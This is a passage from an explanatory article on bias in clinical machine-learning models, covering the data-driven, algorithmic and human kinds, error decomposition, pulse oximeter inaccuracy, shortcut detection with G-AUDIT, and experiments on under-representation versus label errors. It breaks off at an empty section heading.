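# Data-driven, algorithmic and human bias in clinical machine learning

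## What are the three kinds of bias, and how are they told apart?

Clinical machine learning uses the records of past patients to build models that estimate, for example, whether a new patient's skin lesion is malignant or how likely the patient is to have a heart attack within five years. These models often work less well for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers call this problem bias and look for its causes in the data, the algorithm and the people who work with them. In *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care*, Norori, Hu and colleagues (2021) called the three kinds data-driven, algorithmic and human bias. These names are useful, but the kinds are harder to separate than the names suggest, and a hospital that mistakes one cause for another may pay for a fix that does nothing.

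### How a clinical model works, and how to measure it

ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, is a useful example because *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines its results in detail. Its developers began with 5,909 patients who joined their studies between 1999 and 2012. Each patient is a case, made up of what doctors knew before the operation and a label, the answer the model must learn to predict (here, benign or malignant). Training means adjusting the model until its predictions fit the labels. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over all the cases.

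Researchers then test the model. In internal validation, they use patients from the population that supplied the training cases. External validation is a harder test because the patients come from another place, period or setting. The external validation of ADNEX included 894 women who entered a later study between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

To use the model, doctors also need a decision threshold, a level of risk above which they act. A common choice for ADNEX is 10%, and women above it may be considered for more extensive surgery. Choosing this threshold is a value judgement, because it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer that is correctly treated with one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

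At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and missed 20. Its miss rate, the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy, was therefore 4.6%. It also flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours, a false positive rate of 36%. Both rates depend on the threshold, unlike the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

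A model can have a good AUC even if its predicted risks are wrong. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the threshold. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, is a separate property, and ADNEX did worse on it. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than it predicted.

An auditor looks for bias by computing the same figures for each subgroup, meaning patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age band, recorded race or skin tone. The counts below are for an invented model with a threshold of 20%.

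| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 29 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 11 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 4 |
| Healthy and cleared | 720 | 156 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 27.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy (share classified correctly) | 90% | 92.5% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average predicted risk | 20% | 13% |
| Share truly ill | 20% | 20% |

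The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it underestimates risk in group B, so more of the ill patients there fall below the threshold. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would seem to serve group B better. The pooled miss rate of 13% does not show the difference between the groups.

Norori and colleagues warned against accuracy too. If 80% of the images in a dataset show healthy tissue, a model that calls every image healthy is 80% accurate. They suggested the F1 score, which compares true positives with false positives and false negatives, and is zero for that model. Van Calster and colleagues later advised against F1. They judged 32 measures on whether the correct probabilities would earn the best score, and on whether the measure either leaves aside the consequences of errors or weighs them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both tests. In the table above, F1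 is 0.78 for group A and 0.79 for group B, so it would have hidden the problem as accuracy does.

### When a difference is unfair

The word "bias" has a statistical sense and a social one. Norori and colleagues say statistical bias exists when a dataset does not reflect the true distribution of the population, and use social bias to refer to inequities that may lead to worse outcomes for some groups. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) defines statistical bias as a mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias can be present even in representative and accurate data, because the state of affairs they record can itself be objectionable.

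Medicine has clear cases of each. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and it systematically reads too high in non-white patients. Norori and colleagues report that low oxygen goes undetected three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. This is a measurement error that a better device would remove. They also report that about 70% of Black patients with melanoma survive five years, against 94% of white patients, and that barriers to care and late diagnosis may contribute. A dataset could record those survival rates accurately, and a model that learned from it would be statistically sound, but a hospital that used the model's forecasts to decide who was worth treating would perpetuate the inequity.

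*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for a moral judgement about it, and notes that some biases raise no question of fairness. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) quotes a similarly neutral definition from the international standards bodies, in which bias is a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Bias in this sense can be necessary, since a clinical model that treated the sick and the healthy alike would be useless.

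Unequal error rates can arise even when a model cannot be improved. Suppose a scan shows either a clear shadow, which means a 90% risk of disease for any patient, or a faint one, which means a 10% risk. One group has 100 patients with clear shadows and 100 with faint ones, while another has 20 and 180. A model that estimates these risks exactly and flags anyone above 50% will miss 10 of the 100 ill patients in the first group (10%) and 18 of the 36 in the second (50%). The second group needs a better test, because the scan contains no further information for the model to learn from.

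Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that when health differs between subgroups, as it does wherever there are disparities, error rates will usually differ too, even with the best possible model for each subgroup. The best model will still be calibrated in every subgroup, provided it can take account of which subgroup a patient belongs to. The 13% in the invented table is therefore more suspicious than the 27.5%, because the low predicted risk in group B is an error that someone could correct, whereas a gap in miss rates might not be. Pfohl and colleagues add that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee fairness, since even an accurate model can do harm, depending on how people use it.

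### The three kinds, and a weak definition

Norori and colleagues separate data-driven, algorithmic and human bias for practical reasons, mostly to do with how visible each is and what can be done about it. Data-driven bias can often be counted. A researcher can see that few images in a skin collection show dark skin, or infer ancestry from genetic data. But poverty and sexual orientation cannot be identified from most biomedical datasets unless someone recorded them. Algorithmic bias has technical remedies, such as giving rare classes more weight in training or forcing the error in each protected group below a set level. They consider human bias among the hardest to find and reduce, because it can stem from old prejudices that are subtle at the level of society. It also affects which problems developers choose to work on.

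The middle category, algorithmic bias, is not clearly separated from data-driven bias. The article's definition begins with an algorithm "trained on biased data", which will probably reinforce the patterns of the dominant group. But in that case the fault was already in the data. A network that fails on dark skin because it was trained on hardly any would count as both kinds of bias, and the reader has no way to choose between them. Elsewhere in the article, "algorithmic bias" covers nearly everything, including unrepresentative data, human prejudice and poor regulation. The example after the definition, about 80% healthy images, does not help either, because it concerns an imbalance between sick and healthy cases, not between demographic groups.

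*AI-driven healthcare* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "algorithmic bias" when an algorithm magnifies a bias in its training data or when its own design introduces one. This suggests a way to separate algorithmic bias from data-driven bias, which is to measure the bias in the training data and count only what the algorithm adds to it as algorithmic.

### The test of the error-free model

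*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), a paper on medical imaging, distinguishes dataset bias from algorithmic bias. It defines dataset bias as the bias that even a "perfect" model, one that makes no error on its training data, would reflect. Algorithmic bias concerns the errors of imperfect models. The two can occur separately. For example, a model trained on an unbiased dataset may still serve groups unequally because it was poorly trained.

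To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose 100 men and 100 women all have the same heart disease. Their doctors diagnosed 95 of the men and 80 of the women, and those diagnoses became the labels. An error-free model would reproduce the labels exactly, so it would miss 5 men and 20 women, a gap of 15 percentage points that comes entirely from the data. If the hospital's actual model misses 8 men and 30 women, the gap is 22 points, and the extra 7 are algorithmic. This calculation requires an independent way of knowing who was ill, such as a later scan, because the error-free model would look faultless for both sexes if it were measured against the labels alone.

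Zero training error is an awkward standard. Large neural networks often come close to it, as Jones and colleagues point out, and they can do so by memorising their training cases, which doesn't help with new patients. The Bayes-optimal model that Pfohl and colleagues use is a better standard. It returns the true probability of the label for every combination of inputs. Any gap that this model would still have comes from the data or the disease itself, and need not be unfair. A larger gap in the real model needs another explanation.

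This test is hard to apply when one group has too few patients. If the training data contain 30,000 well-labelled photographs of pale skin and 30 of dark skin, it seems best to count the resulting gap in performance as data-driven, since more patients would fix it. A strict reading of the test could attribute the whole gap to the algorithm, because the ideal model, which in effect has seen unlimited photographs from the same clinics, might have no gap. Data-driven bias is then unequal performance that comes from which patients are in the training data, how many there are and how they were measured. Algorithmic bias is unequal performance added by the model or its training procedure, and it changes when someone trains a different model on the same cases. Some gaps can be narrowed by changing either the data or the model, and there is probably no clean way to divide those between the two kinds.

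### Where human judgement fits

Human bias is unequal treatment of groups that enters through the judgements of clinicians, annotators, researchers or developers. Its contribution to the gap is already counted in the other two kinds of bias. In the heart patient example, all 15 points of dataset bias came from doctors who overlooked the disease more often in women. Their opinions were recorded as labels, which the error-free model would copy.

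This route is common because many medical labels are opinions. Norori and colleagues note that diagnoses and disease rating scales may carry the cognitive biases of the staff who recorded them, and that clinicians underestimate women's pain more often than men's. They also cite the scoring of sleep recordings, where two experts agree on only 70 to 80% of scores and an expert who rescores a recording matches their first scores about 90% of the time. Such disagreement does not harm fairness if it affects everyone equally, but it becomes label bias if it makes labels wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one subgroup than for another.

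Judgement can also enter through the people who build the model, who choose what to predict (health costs instead of illness, in one well-known case), which measure to optimise and where to set the threshold.

Label bias can also come from a machine. Jones and colleagues describe a hypothetical language model that reads radiologists' reports and produces labels for chest X-rays. Because it learned from more English than Spanish, it makes more mistakes with the Spanish reports. The language model's problem is a shortage of data, but its mistakes become label bias for an image model that later learns from those labels, even though no clinician misjudged anyone.

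"Data-driven" and "algorithmic" refer to the stage of building a model at which an inequality arises, while "human" refers to where it came from, so the same inequality can be both human and data-driven.

### Other divisions, and an objection

Other writers classify bias differently, and the terms are still not standard. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing, technical and emergent. Pre-existing bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias comes from design constraints and decisions, and emergent bias appears only when a system is used with people or in conditions its designers had not planned for. *Fairness or Fallacy?* (Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) still cites that scheme but organizes its own survey of 23 papers on disease detection under four other headings: algorithmic, demographic, model and deployment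 bias.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts data-driven and algorithmic bias in a single category. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) calls this category statistical and computational bias, and notes that it can arise without prejudice. It then splits the human side in two. Human bias lies in how individuals and groups think, such as the mental shortcuts people take when making decisions. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose ordinary rules favour some groups, even without ill will. Norori and colleagues blur this distinction, which matters because a referral policy that keeps poorer patients away from a specialist clinic is not really anyone's misjudgement. However, the single computational category is too coarse for tracing a model's fault to either the data or the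 algorithm.

*Biases in AI* (2025), a review of healthcare systems, instead classifies bias by stage in the life of a model. It lists input bias, which is checked by analysing the dataset; system bias, which is checked with measures of the development process; and application bias, which is checked by comparing outcomes. Application bias arises when clinicians use the model, for instance if they rely on it too much, and it has no clear place in the division by Norori and colleagues. The boundaries between categories vary here too, because the review counts data cleaning and the handling of outliers as system bias, while others would call them faults of the data.

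The most serious objection to separating the three kinds of bias comes from the same review, which argues that data biases themselves originate in human, social or organisational biases. People decided whom to recruit and what to measure, and people wrote the algorithm, so perhaps all bias is human. NIST comes close to this view when it acknowledges that a great deal of AI bias stems from human and institutional biases, and Schwartz and colleagues complain that organisations default to overly technical solutions. The objection seems right about responsibility, since nobody should be able to excuse a harmful model by blaming the data.

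The division into three kinds is much less help to someone who has to repair a model. Jones and colleagues argue that different sources of dataset bias can look identical in the data but need different treatment. If a group is missing because its members could not get to the clinic, collecting more of its patients or rebalancing the sample may work. If the group's labels are wrong, adding patients with the same wrong labels will only teach the model the error more precisely. The cases may instead need relabelling by one consistent standard. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, similarly distinguish remedies by the stage at which they are applied. Changes to the data before training matter most when the data are the main problem, changes to the training suit models that need fairness built into them, and adjustments to the output are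 mainly useful for models that a hospital already uses.

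## How does the make-up of training data disadvantage some patients?

Collecting data from more patients, the usual remedy for data-driven bias, helps with only some of the ways training data can disadvantage a subgroup. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows why by splitting a model's error for each subgroup into three parts.

### Noise, misfit and variance

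Suppose a hospital could train the same type of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of patients. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the variables available, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Misfit is the difference between the best model's prediction and the typical prediction of the hospital's models. It is large when the model is too rigid for a subgroup, as when a straight line is fitted to a risk that stays low in women until menopause and then climbs. (Chen and colleagues call misfit by its statistical name, "bias".) Variance is the error that arises because each sample produces a slightly different model.

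A subgroup's error is the sum of its noise, misfit and variance. The gap between two subgroups is therefore:

gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (misfit A − misfit B) + (variance A − variance B) |

This holds for miss rates and false positive rates as well as for overall error. When predictions are either right or wrong, the noise and variance terms have weights that can be negative. For example, if the typical prediction for a patient is wrong, a model that predicts something different does better.

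The error rates below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Misfit | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Variance | 3% | 8% | 5 points |
| Total error | 13% | 23% | 10 points |

More patients of the same kind would reduce the variance, and with unlimited numbers the gap would fall from 10 points to 5. A more flexible model could remove the misfit, though flexible models tend to have more variance. The remaining 4 points are noise, which is the error that even the best possible model would make. A new measurement can reduce it. For example, two women may have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and only a scan would show that one has a narrowed artery.

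Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between subgroups, a model can have equal error rates only if it is given new information or predicts less well than it could. In the table, group B's error cannot fall below 12% with the present variables, so group A's would have to rise from its minimum of 8% to match. Noise accounted for the entire gap in the earlier example of clear and faint shadows on a scan.

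The three parts are harder to measure than to define. An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled patients, but estimates of noise depend on assumptions about the data. Plotting each subgroup's error against the number of training cases, *n*, partly solves this problem. The curve usually follows α*n*^(−β) + δ, where α and β describe how quickly the error falls and δ is the floor it approaches. The floor contains the noise and any misfit that more data won't remove. All of this assumes that the labels are correct and that future patients will resemble the training cases, and neither assumption is safe in medicine.

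### Too few patients

When a subgroup has few cases in the training data, the model's predictions for it have high variance, because a few unusual patients can change what the model learns about the whole subgroup. The best-documented example comes from heart MRI, where segmentation models outline the heart's chambers and muscle so that doctors can calculate measures such as how much blood it pumps. Researchers measure how closely each outline overlaps with an expert's using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

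*Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) used the scans of 5,903 people from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. About 80% of them were White. The average Dice score was 0.935 for White people, 0.859 for Black people and 0.845 for people of mixed race. The experts who drew the reference outlines did not know anyone's race, so prejudice in the labels probably does not explain the gap. The sample had about as many men as women, and their scores were almost identical.

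*A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) varied the proportion of women in the training set and found no significant effect on the scores. A small share of the training data seems to harm a subgroup only if its images differ from the others in a way that affects the model's predictions.

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) looked for that difference by training a network to predict race from a single scan, using 218 Black and 218 White participants matched by age and sex. The network was 96% accurate. Accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance, when images were cropped tightly around the heart, but was still 91% when the heart was blurred out. So the hearts looked much alike, and most of the difference lay around them, in the fat under the skin and in artefacts of the scanning process. Cropping the training images narrowed the gap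 in segmentation but did not close it.

In a later experiment with a more extreme imbalance, *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people. The median Dice scores were 0.896 for White people and 0.846 for Black people. When the 15 people's scans were repeated until both groups appeared equally often in training, the scores became 0.894 and 0.891. Since this added no new patients, the 15 people's scans must already have held most of the necessary information. Standard training had made poor use of it because 15 people hardly affect an average over 4,236, so the gap is as much algorithmic as data-driven.

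The original model also showed no significant gap when the team tested it on 84 patients at a London hospital. It scored 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients, and repeating the scans did not help. The test was small and used only images of the relaxed heart, so it can't rule out a modest gap. Still, an audit of one collection of scans may be a poor guide to how a model performs at another hospital.

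### Patients nobody recruited

If the training data include no patients of a certain kind, developers have no scans of them to repeat, and the model has to extrapolate. Norori and colleagues gave the example of programs for scoring sleep recordings that developers had trained on healthy young people. These programs often failed on older patients with sleep disorders.

Medical AI research leaves out patients from much of the world. Evans's *the home field algorithm* summarises a review of 171 studies in which 28.7% of patient cohorts came from China and 18.9% from the United States. None of the studies involved a low-income country. White patients made up 49.1% of the total and Asian patients 42.6%, so few came from any other group. Nearly two-thirds of the studies tested their model on a group with a substantial sex imbalance. If the test group omits the same patients as the training data,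 testing cannot reveal how the model fails for them. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that 62% of studies of AI devices used small, homogeneous groups, and that the studies often excluded pregnant women, children and people who did not speak English.

Training data often underrepresents some patients for mundane reasons. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) examined how a Spanish project on diseases of ageing gathered its data in *Bias by Design?*. Most participants lived in cities because the hospitals were there, and rural patients would have had to travel. One study recruited at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be richer. In a study of hearing loss, most participants had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer, so the findings may not apply to people with another brand.

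### Diseases that are more common, or look different

A dataset can include plenty of patients from a subgroup and still misrepresent how common disease is among them. Suppose people from a poor district go to a skin clinic only when they have a worrying lesion, so that 30% of their lesions in the training data are malignant. The hospital then uses the model to screen people in the same district, where only 5% of lesions are malignant. A visible feature that is three times as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones should raise the estimated risk from 5% to about 14%, but the model will estimate 56%. Its AUC within the district might still be good, but its calibration would be very poor.

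*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) treats the make-up of training data as a separate mechanism from differences in how illness appears across subgroups. In its example of such differences, one region's policy is to refer patients for an ultrasound later than other regions do, so their scans show a more advanced stage of the same disease. Biology can also cause these differences, as when heart disease takes different forms in men and women.

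A model can cope with such differences if it can tell the subgroups apart. Jones and Glocker express this with the law of total probability:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *x*, *a*) · p(*a* | *x*)

Here *x* is the image, *y* the diagnosis and *a* the subgroup. The predicted risk is an average of the subgroups' risks, weighted by how likely the image is to belong to each subgroup. Suppose a certain image means a 10% risk for a man and a 40% risk for a woman, and 80% of the patients with such images are men. If the image contains no further information about sex, the best prediction is 16% for everyone, which is far too low for the women. If the patient's sex can be determined from the image, a flexible model trained on enough cases can learn separate rules for men and women.

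A patient's sex is much easier to identify from some medical images than from others. In Jones and Glocker's tests, a network identified sex with an AUC of at least 0.98 from chest X-rays but only 0.64 from retinal photographs. Giving a model the patient's recorded sex therefore adds information when it analyses retinal photographs, but almost none when it analyses chest X-rays.

Models that classify skin images probably disadvantage patients with darker skin both because the training data include few of them and because their images look different. In 2021 Norori and colleagues reported that networks for classifying skin lesions were often trained on datasets in which about 5% to 10% of patients were Black, and that their accuracy on Black patients was around half of what their creators had claimed. The original test images may also have been easier in other ways, so the difference in accuracy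 may not be due to skin color alone. Roxana Daneshjou's team provided better evidence in 2022. According to Lee and colleagues, the team found lower accuracy on darker skin than on lighter skin, and further training on diverse images closed the gap.

### Variables that predict well for only one group

A measurement can be accurate for everyone and still be more useful for some patients than for others. Chen and colleagues tested a model that predicted deaths in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of 25,879 intensive care patients' stays. White patients made up 70.8% of the total, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, and the highest for those recorded as "Other". Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

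The gaps were wider within some diseases. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the five ethnic groups, and among heart patients from 5% to 20%. Some of that spread may be due to chance, since the smaller groups tended to have the highest or lowest rates. With more training data, errors fell in every group and some of the gaps narrowed, but the error rates seemed to be levelling off above zero. If so, the remaining differences come from noise in the data or a poorly fitting model, and the hospital might do better to record new kinds of information about its cancer patients than to add more patients' records.

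Polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's inherited susceptibility to a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, have a related problem. Norori and colleagues reported that 81% of the studies used to estimate those effects were of people of European ancestry. Often a variant in the score does not cause disease but is inherited together with one that does. How often the two are inherited together depends on ancestry, so a variant that predicts disease well in people of European ancestry may predict little in others. Studying more people from other populations would correct the weight given to each variant, but where a variant carries hardly any information, researchers need to measure different ones. The 81% figure is a share of studies and does not by itself measure how much accuracy the scores lose.

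### The pulse oximeter

Some patients are included in the data, but their pulse oximeter readings are wrong. AARC's *More Evidence Suggests Pulse Oximetry Fails People of Color* (2026) describes a British study of 903 critically ill patients in 24 intensive care units. The researchers compared readings from five devices with blood tests taken at the same time and found that the devices missed low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin. The advocacy group Public Citizen cites a larger 2023 study of more than 24,000 COVID-19 hospitalisations, in which the oximeter read at least 4% above the blood test in nearly 20% of Black or Hispanic patients and 13% of White patients.

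The effect of a device's error on a model depends on whether the error is constant or random. If a device always read three points too high on dark skin, a model with access to skin tone could learn that 94% in a patient with dark skin means the same as 91% in a patient with light skin. Random error is worse, because no model can recover information that the device failed to capture. Even a constant error does harm when the data don't include skin tone, because race is only a rough substitute for it.

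Oximeter errors can also enter the labels used to train a model. Doctors often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, checked how many breathing events visible in the airflow also met a standard oxygen criterion. Oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer events in Black participants than in White ones. A model trained on severity grades from such scoring would learn this undercount.

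The obvious fix is a better oximeter. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports laboratory tests of 34 oximeters on healthy adults. Only 22 met the accuracy limit in the 2013 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and 21 met expected international criteria that also restrict differences in performance between skin tones. The FDA has since drafted guidance that recommends trials with at least 150 participants across three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers have been slow to follow such advice. Sleep Review describes an analysis that found a term for race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016.

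Newer pulse oximeters may be better. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a typical error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. Buyers should still ask for the figures by skin tone, because a sensor with a small overall error can read too high on light skin and too low on dark skin, or the reverse.

### Counting patients, and what nobody recorded

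The simplest audit compares each subgroup's share of the training data with its share of the patients the model will serve. Outsiders often cannot make even this comparison. Shannon Walston of Osaka Metropolitan University, who led a 2026 review of how commercial radiology AI reports demographic subgroups, called poor reporting a "systemic problem".

Developers who have the data can still count only what someone recorded. In the Spanish project, nobody had recorded gender separately from sex. The hearing loss study recorded occupation, but its standard categories did not include homemakers. When the researchers added that category, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men. The original categories would have misdescribed these women's work, in a study where noise at work was a possible cause of the disease.

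Counting patients by one characteristic at a time can also miss imbalances in combinations of characteristics. In the project's Alzheimer's study, women were on average two years younger than men among both healthy participants and those with Alzheimer's, and four years younger among those with mild impairment. A model could treat an effect of age as a sign of disease in one sex. The same risk arose across the project because healthy volunteers tended to be younger than patients.

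### Shortcuts and the G-AUDIT method

In that example, age could become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and often placed a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. The other was a general practice with fewer cancers and a different camera. A model could score well by recognising the ruler or the camera. It would tend to underestimate the risk for someone who sends in a smartphone picture with no ruler, which may be the only option for a patient who lives far from a specialist. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings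 with cancer and produced 40% more false positives when the markings were present.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA to find such features before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It gives each recorded attribute two scores, utility and detectability. Utility is how much knowing the attribute, *A*, reduces uncertainty about the label, *Y*. It is calculated as H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If lesions with and without rulers are malignant equally often, the ruler has zero utility. Detectability is how well a network can identify the attribute from the image. The researchers train the network on part of the data, have it guess the attribute for the rest, and rotate the parts until every image has a guess. An attribute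 that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

Tests of detectability need to control for the diagnosis, as Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They invented an artefact that did not exist in the images and assigned it more often to malignant lesions. Networks "detected" it well above chance by recognising cancer. The apparent detectability disappeared when the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

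Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, with these results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the network was probably picking up traces of the camera or the clinic. Even a utility as small as 0.05 can matter. When the team added an artificial mark of similar utility to the training images and reversed its link with cancer in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This test was a deliberate worst case, with a mark that was impossible to miss.

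The score of zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not predict whether a lesion in this dataset was malignant, so a model had no reason to use it as a shortcut. A dataset with five dark-skinned patients could get the same score and still be useless for diagnosing dark skin. The analysis also left out images with missing attributes, and G-AUDIT cannot rank an attribute that nobody recorded. The result does not carry over to other collections. In HAM10000, another set of skin images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin type as the second most worrying attribute, behind image source and ahead of rulers and ink marks.

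A high score does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Age, for example, affects the risk of skin cancer, so a clinician has to judge which associations belong in a diagnosis. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value may reflect how ill the patient was or merely how busy the ward was.

Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from clinical notes, which experts had labelled for three kinds of stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. The data could still be biased by race or sex, because the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were all female and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black. A model that relied on the specialty could treat women or Black patients differently without using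 sex or race directly.

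## Does adding patients from missing groups close the gap?

Adding patients from a subgroup reduces its error most when the subgroup has few training cases and its errors come from that shortage. The learning curve is error = α*n*^(−β) + δ, where *n* is the subgroup's number of training cases, α and β are positive constants, and δ is the error that remains however large *n* gets. Adding patients shrinks only the first term, and each extra patient shrinks it less as *n* grows.

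Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. A subgroup with 10,000 patients has an error of 1/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.06, while one with 400 patients has an error of 0.10. Recruiting 2,000 more patients for the smaller subgroup would lower its error to about 0.07 and close three quarters of the gap. The same 2,000 patients would lower the larger subgroup's error by less than 0.001. Returns diminish quickly because, with β = 0.5, halving the part of the error above δ takes four times as many patients.

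Now suppose that the smaller subgroup's floor is 0.08, perhaps because the scan reveals less about the disease in those patients.

| Cases from the smaller subgroup | Error if δ = 0.05 | Error if δ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| 2,400 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

With the higher floor, no amount of data brings the error down to the larger subgroup's 0.06.

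A hospital can't easily tell which curve its model follows. An error of 0.10 at 400 cases fits α = 1 and δ = 0.05, but it also fits α = 0.4 and δ = 0.08. Retraining on only 100 of the cases would give an error of 0.15 on the first curve and 0.12 on the second, so the hospital could tell them apart if it had enough test patients to measure the difference. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is often hard to estimate, because the other term tends to dominate at practical sample sizes.

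The formula also ignores what a model learns about one subgroup from another. It predicts an infinite error at *n* = 0, but much of what a network learns from men's chest X-rays also applies to women's. If each man's X-ray improved the network's accuracy on women a tenth as much as a woman's X-ray would, 10,000 X-rays from men would help as much as 1,000 from women. Two experiments suggest very different answers about how much the missing patients matter.

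### Two experiments

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. They trained networks on images of men only, women only, or mixtures of the two in steps of 25%. The male and female sets contained the same number of cases of each disease, and the team repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

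Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC for women, and those trained only on women had a lower AUC for men. Even when the minority sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balancing the set did not measurably lower performance for the other sex. A network trained on equal numbers did about as well for men as one trained on men alone, as the learning curve predicts for a group with plenty of cases. The same tendency appeared with three network designs and in a second X-ray collection.

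Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Five of their seven datasets were tables on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. The two medical datasets were the same NIH chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs in which the task was to tell tumours from other conditions. In each dataset they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged subgroup from the training data but kept the subgroup in the test set. In a separate experiment they kept the whole subgroup in the training data and changed some of its positive labels to negative, so that ill women, for example, were recorded as healthy.

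The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the miss rate was for women than for men in the X-rays, and for very dark skin than for lighter skin in the photographs. Each figure is an average of ten training runs.

| Change to the training data | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 20% of the subgroup removed | 4 | 11 |
| 80% removed | 3 | 11 |
| All removed | 6 | 11 |
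| 20% of positive labels flipped | 9 | 16 |
| 80% flipped | 40 | 21 |
| All flipped | 48 | 28 |

Removing the subgroup had little effect in most of the non-medical data too. It significantly widened the gap between men and women in predictions of income, from 8 points to 21, but narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people from 36 to 29. Ceccon and colleagues concluded that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data and that wrong labels matter more.

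The most extreme rows exaggerate the contrast, since no clinic overlooks every ill woman. The 20% row is more realistic. The difference there is smaller, but mislabelling a fifth of the ill women still did slightly more harm than leaving out every woman.

### Why the results differ

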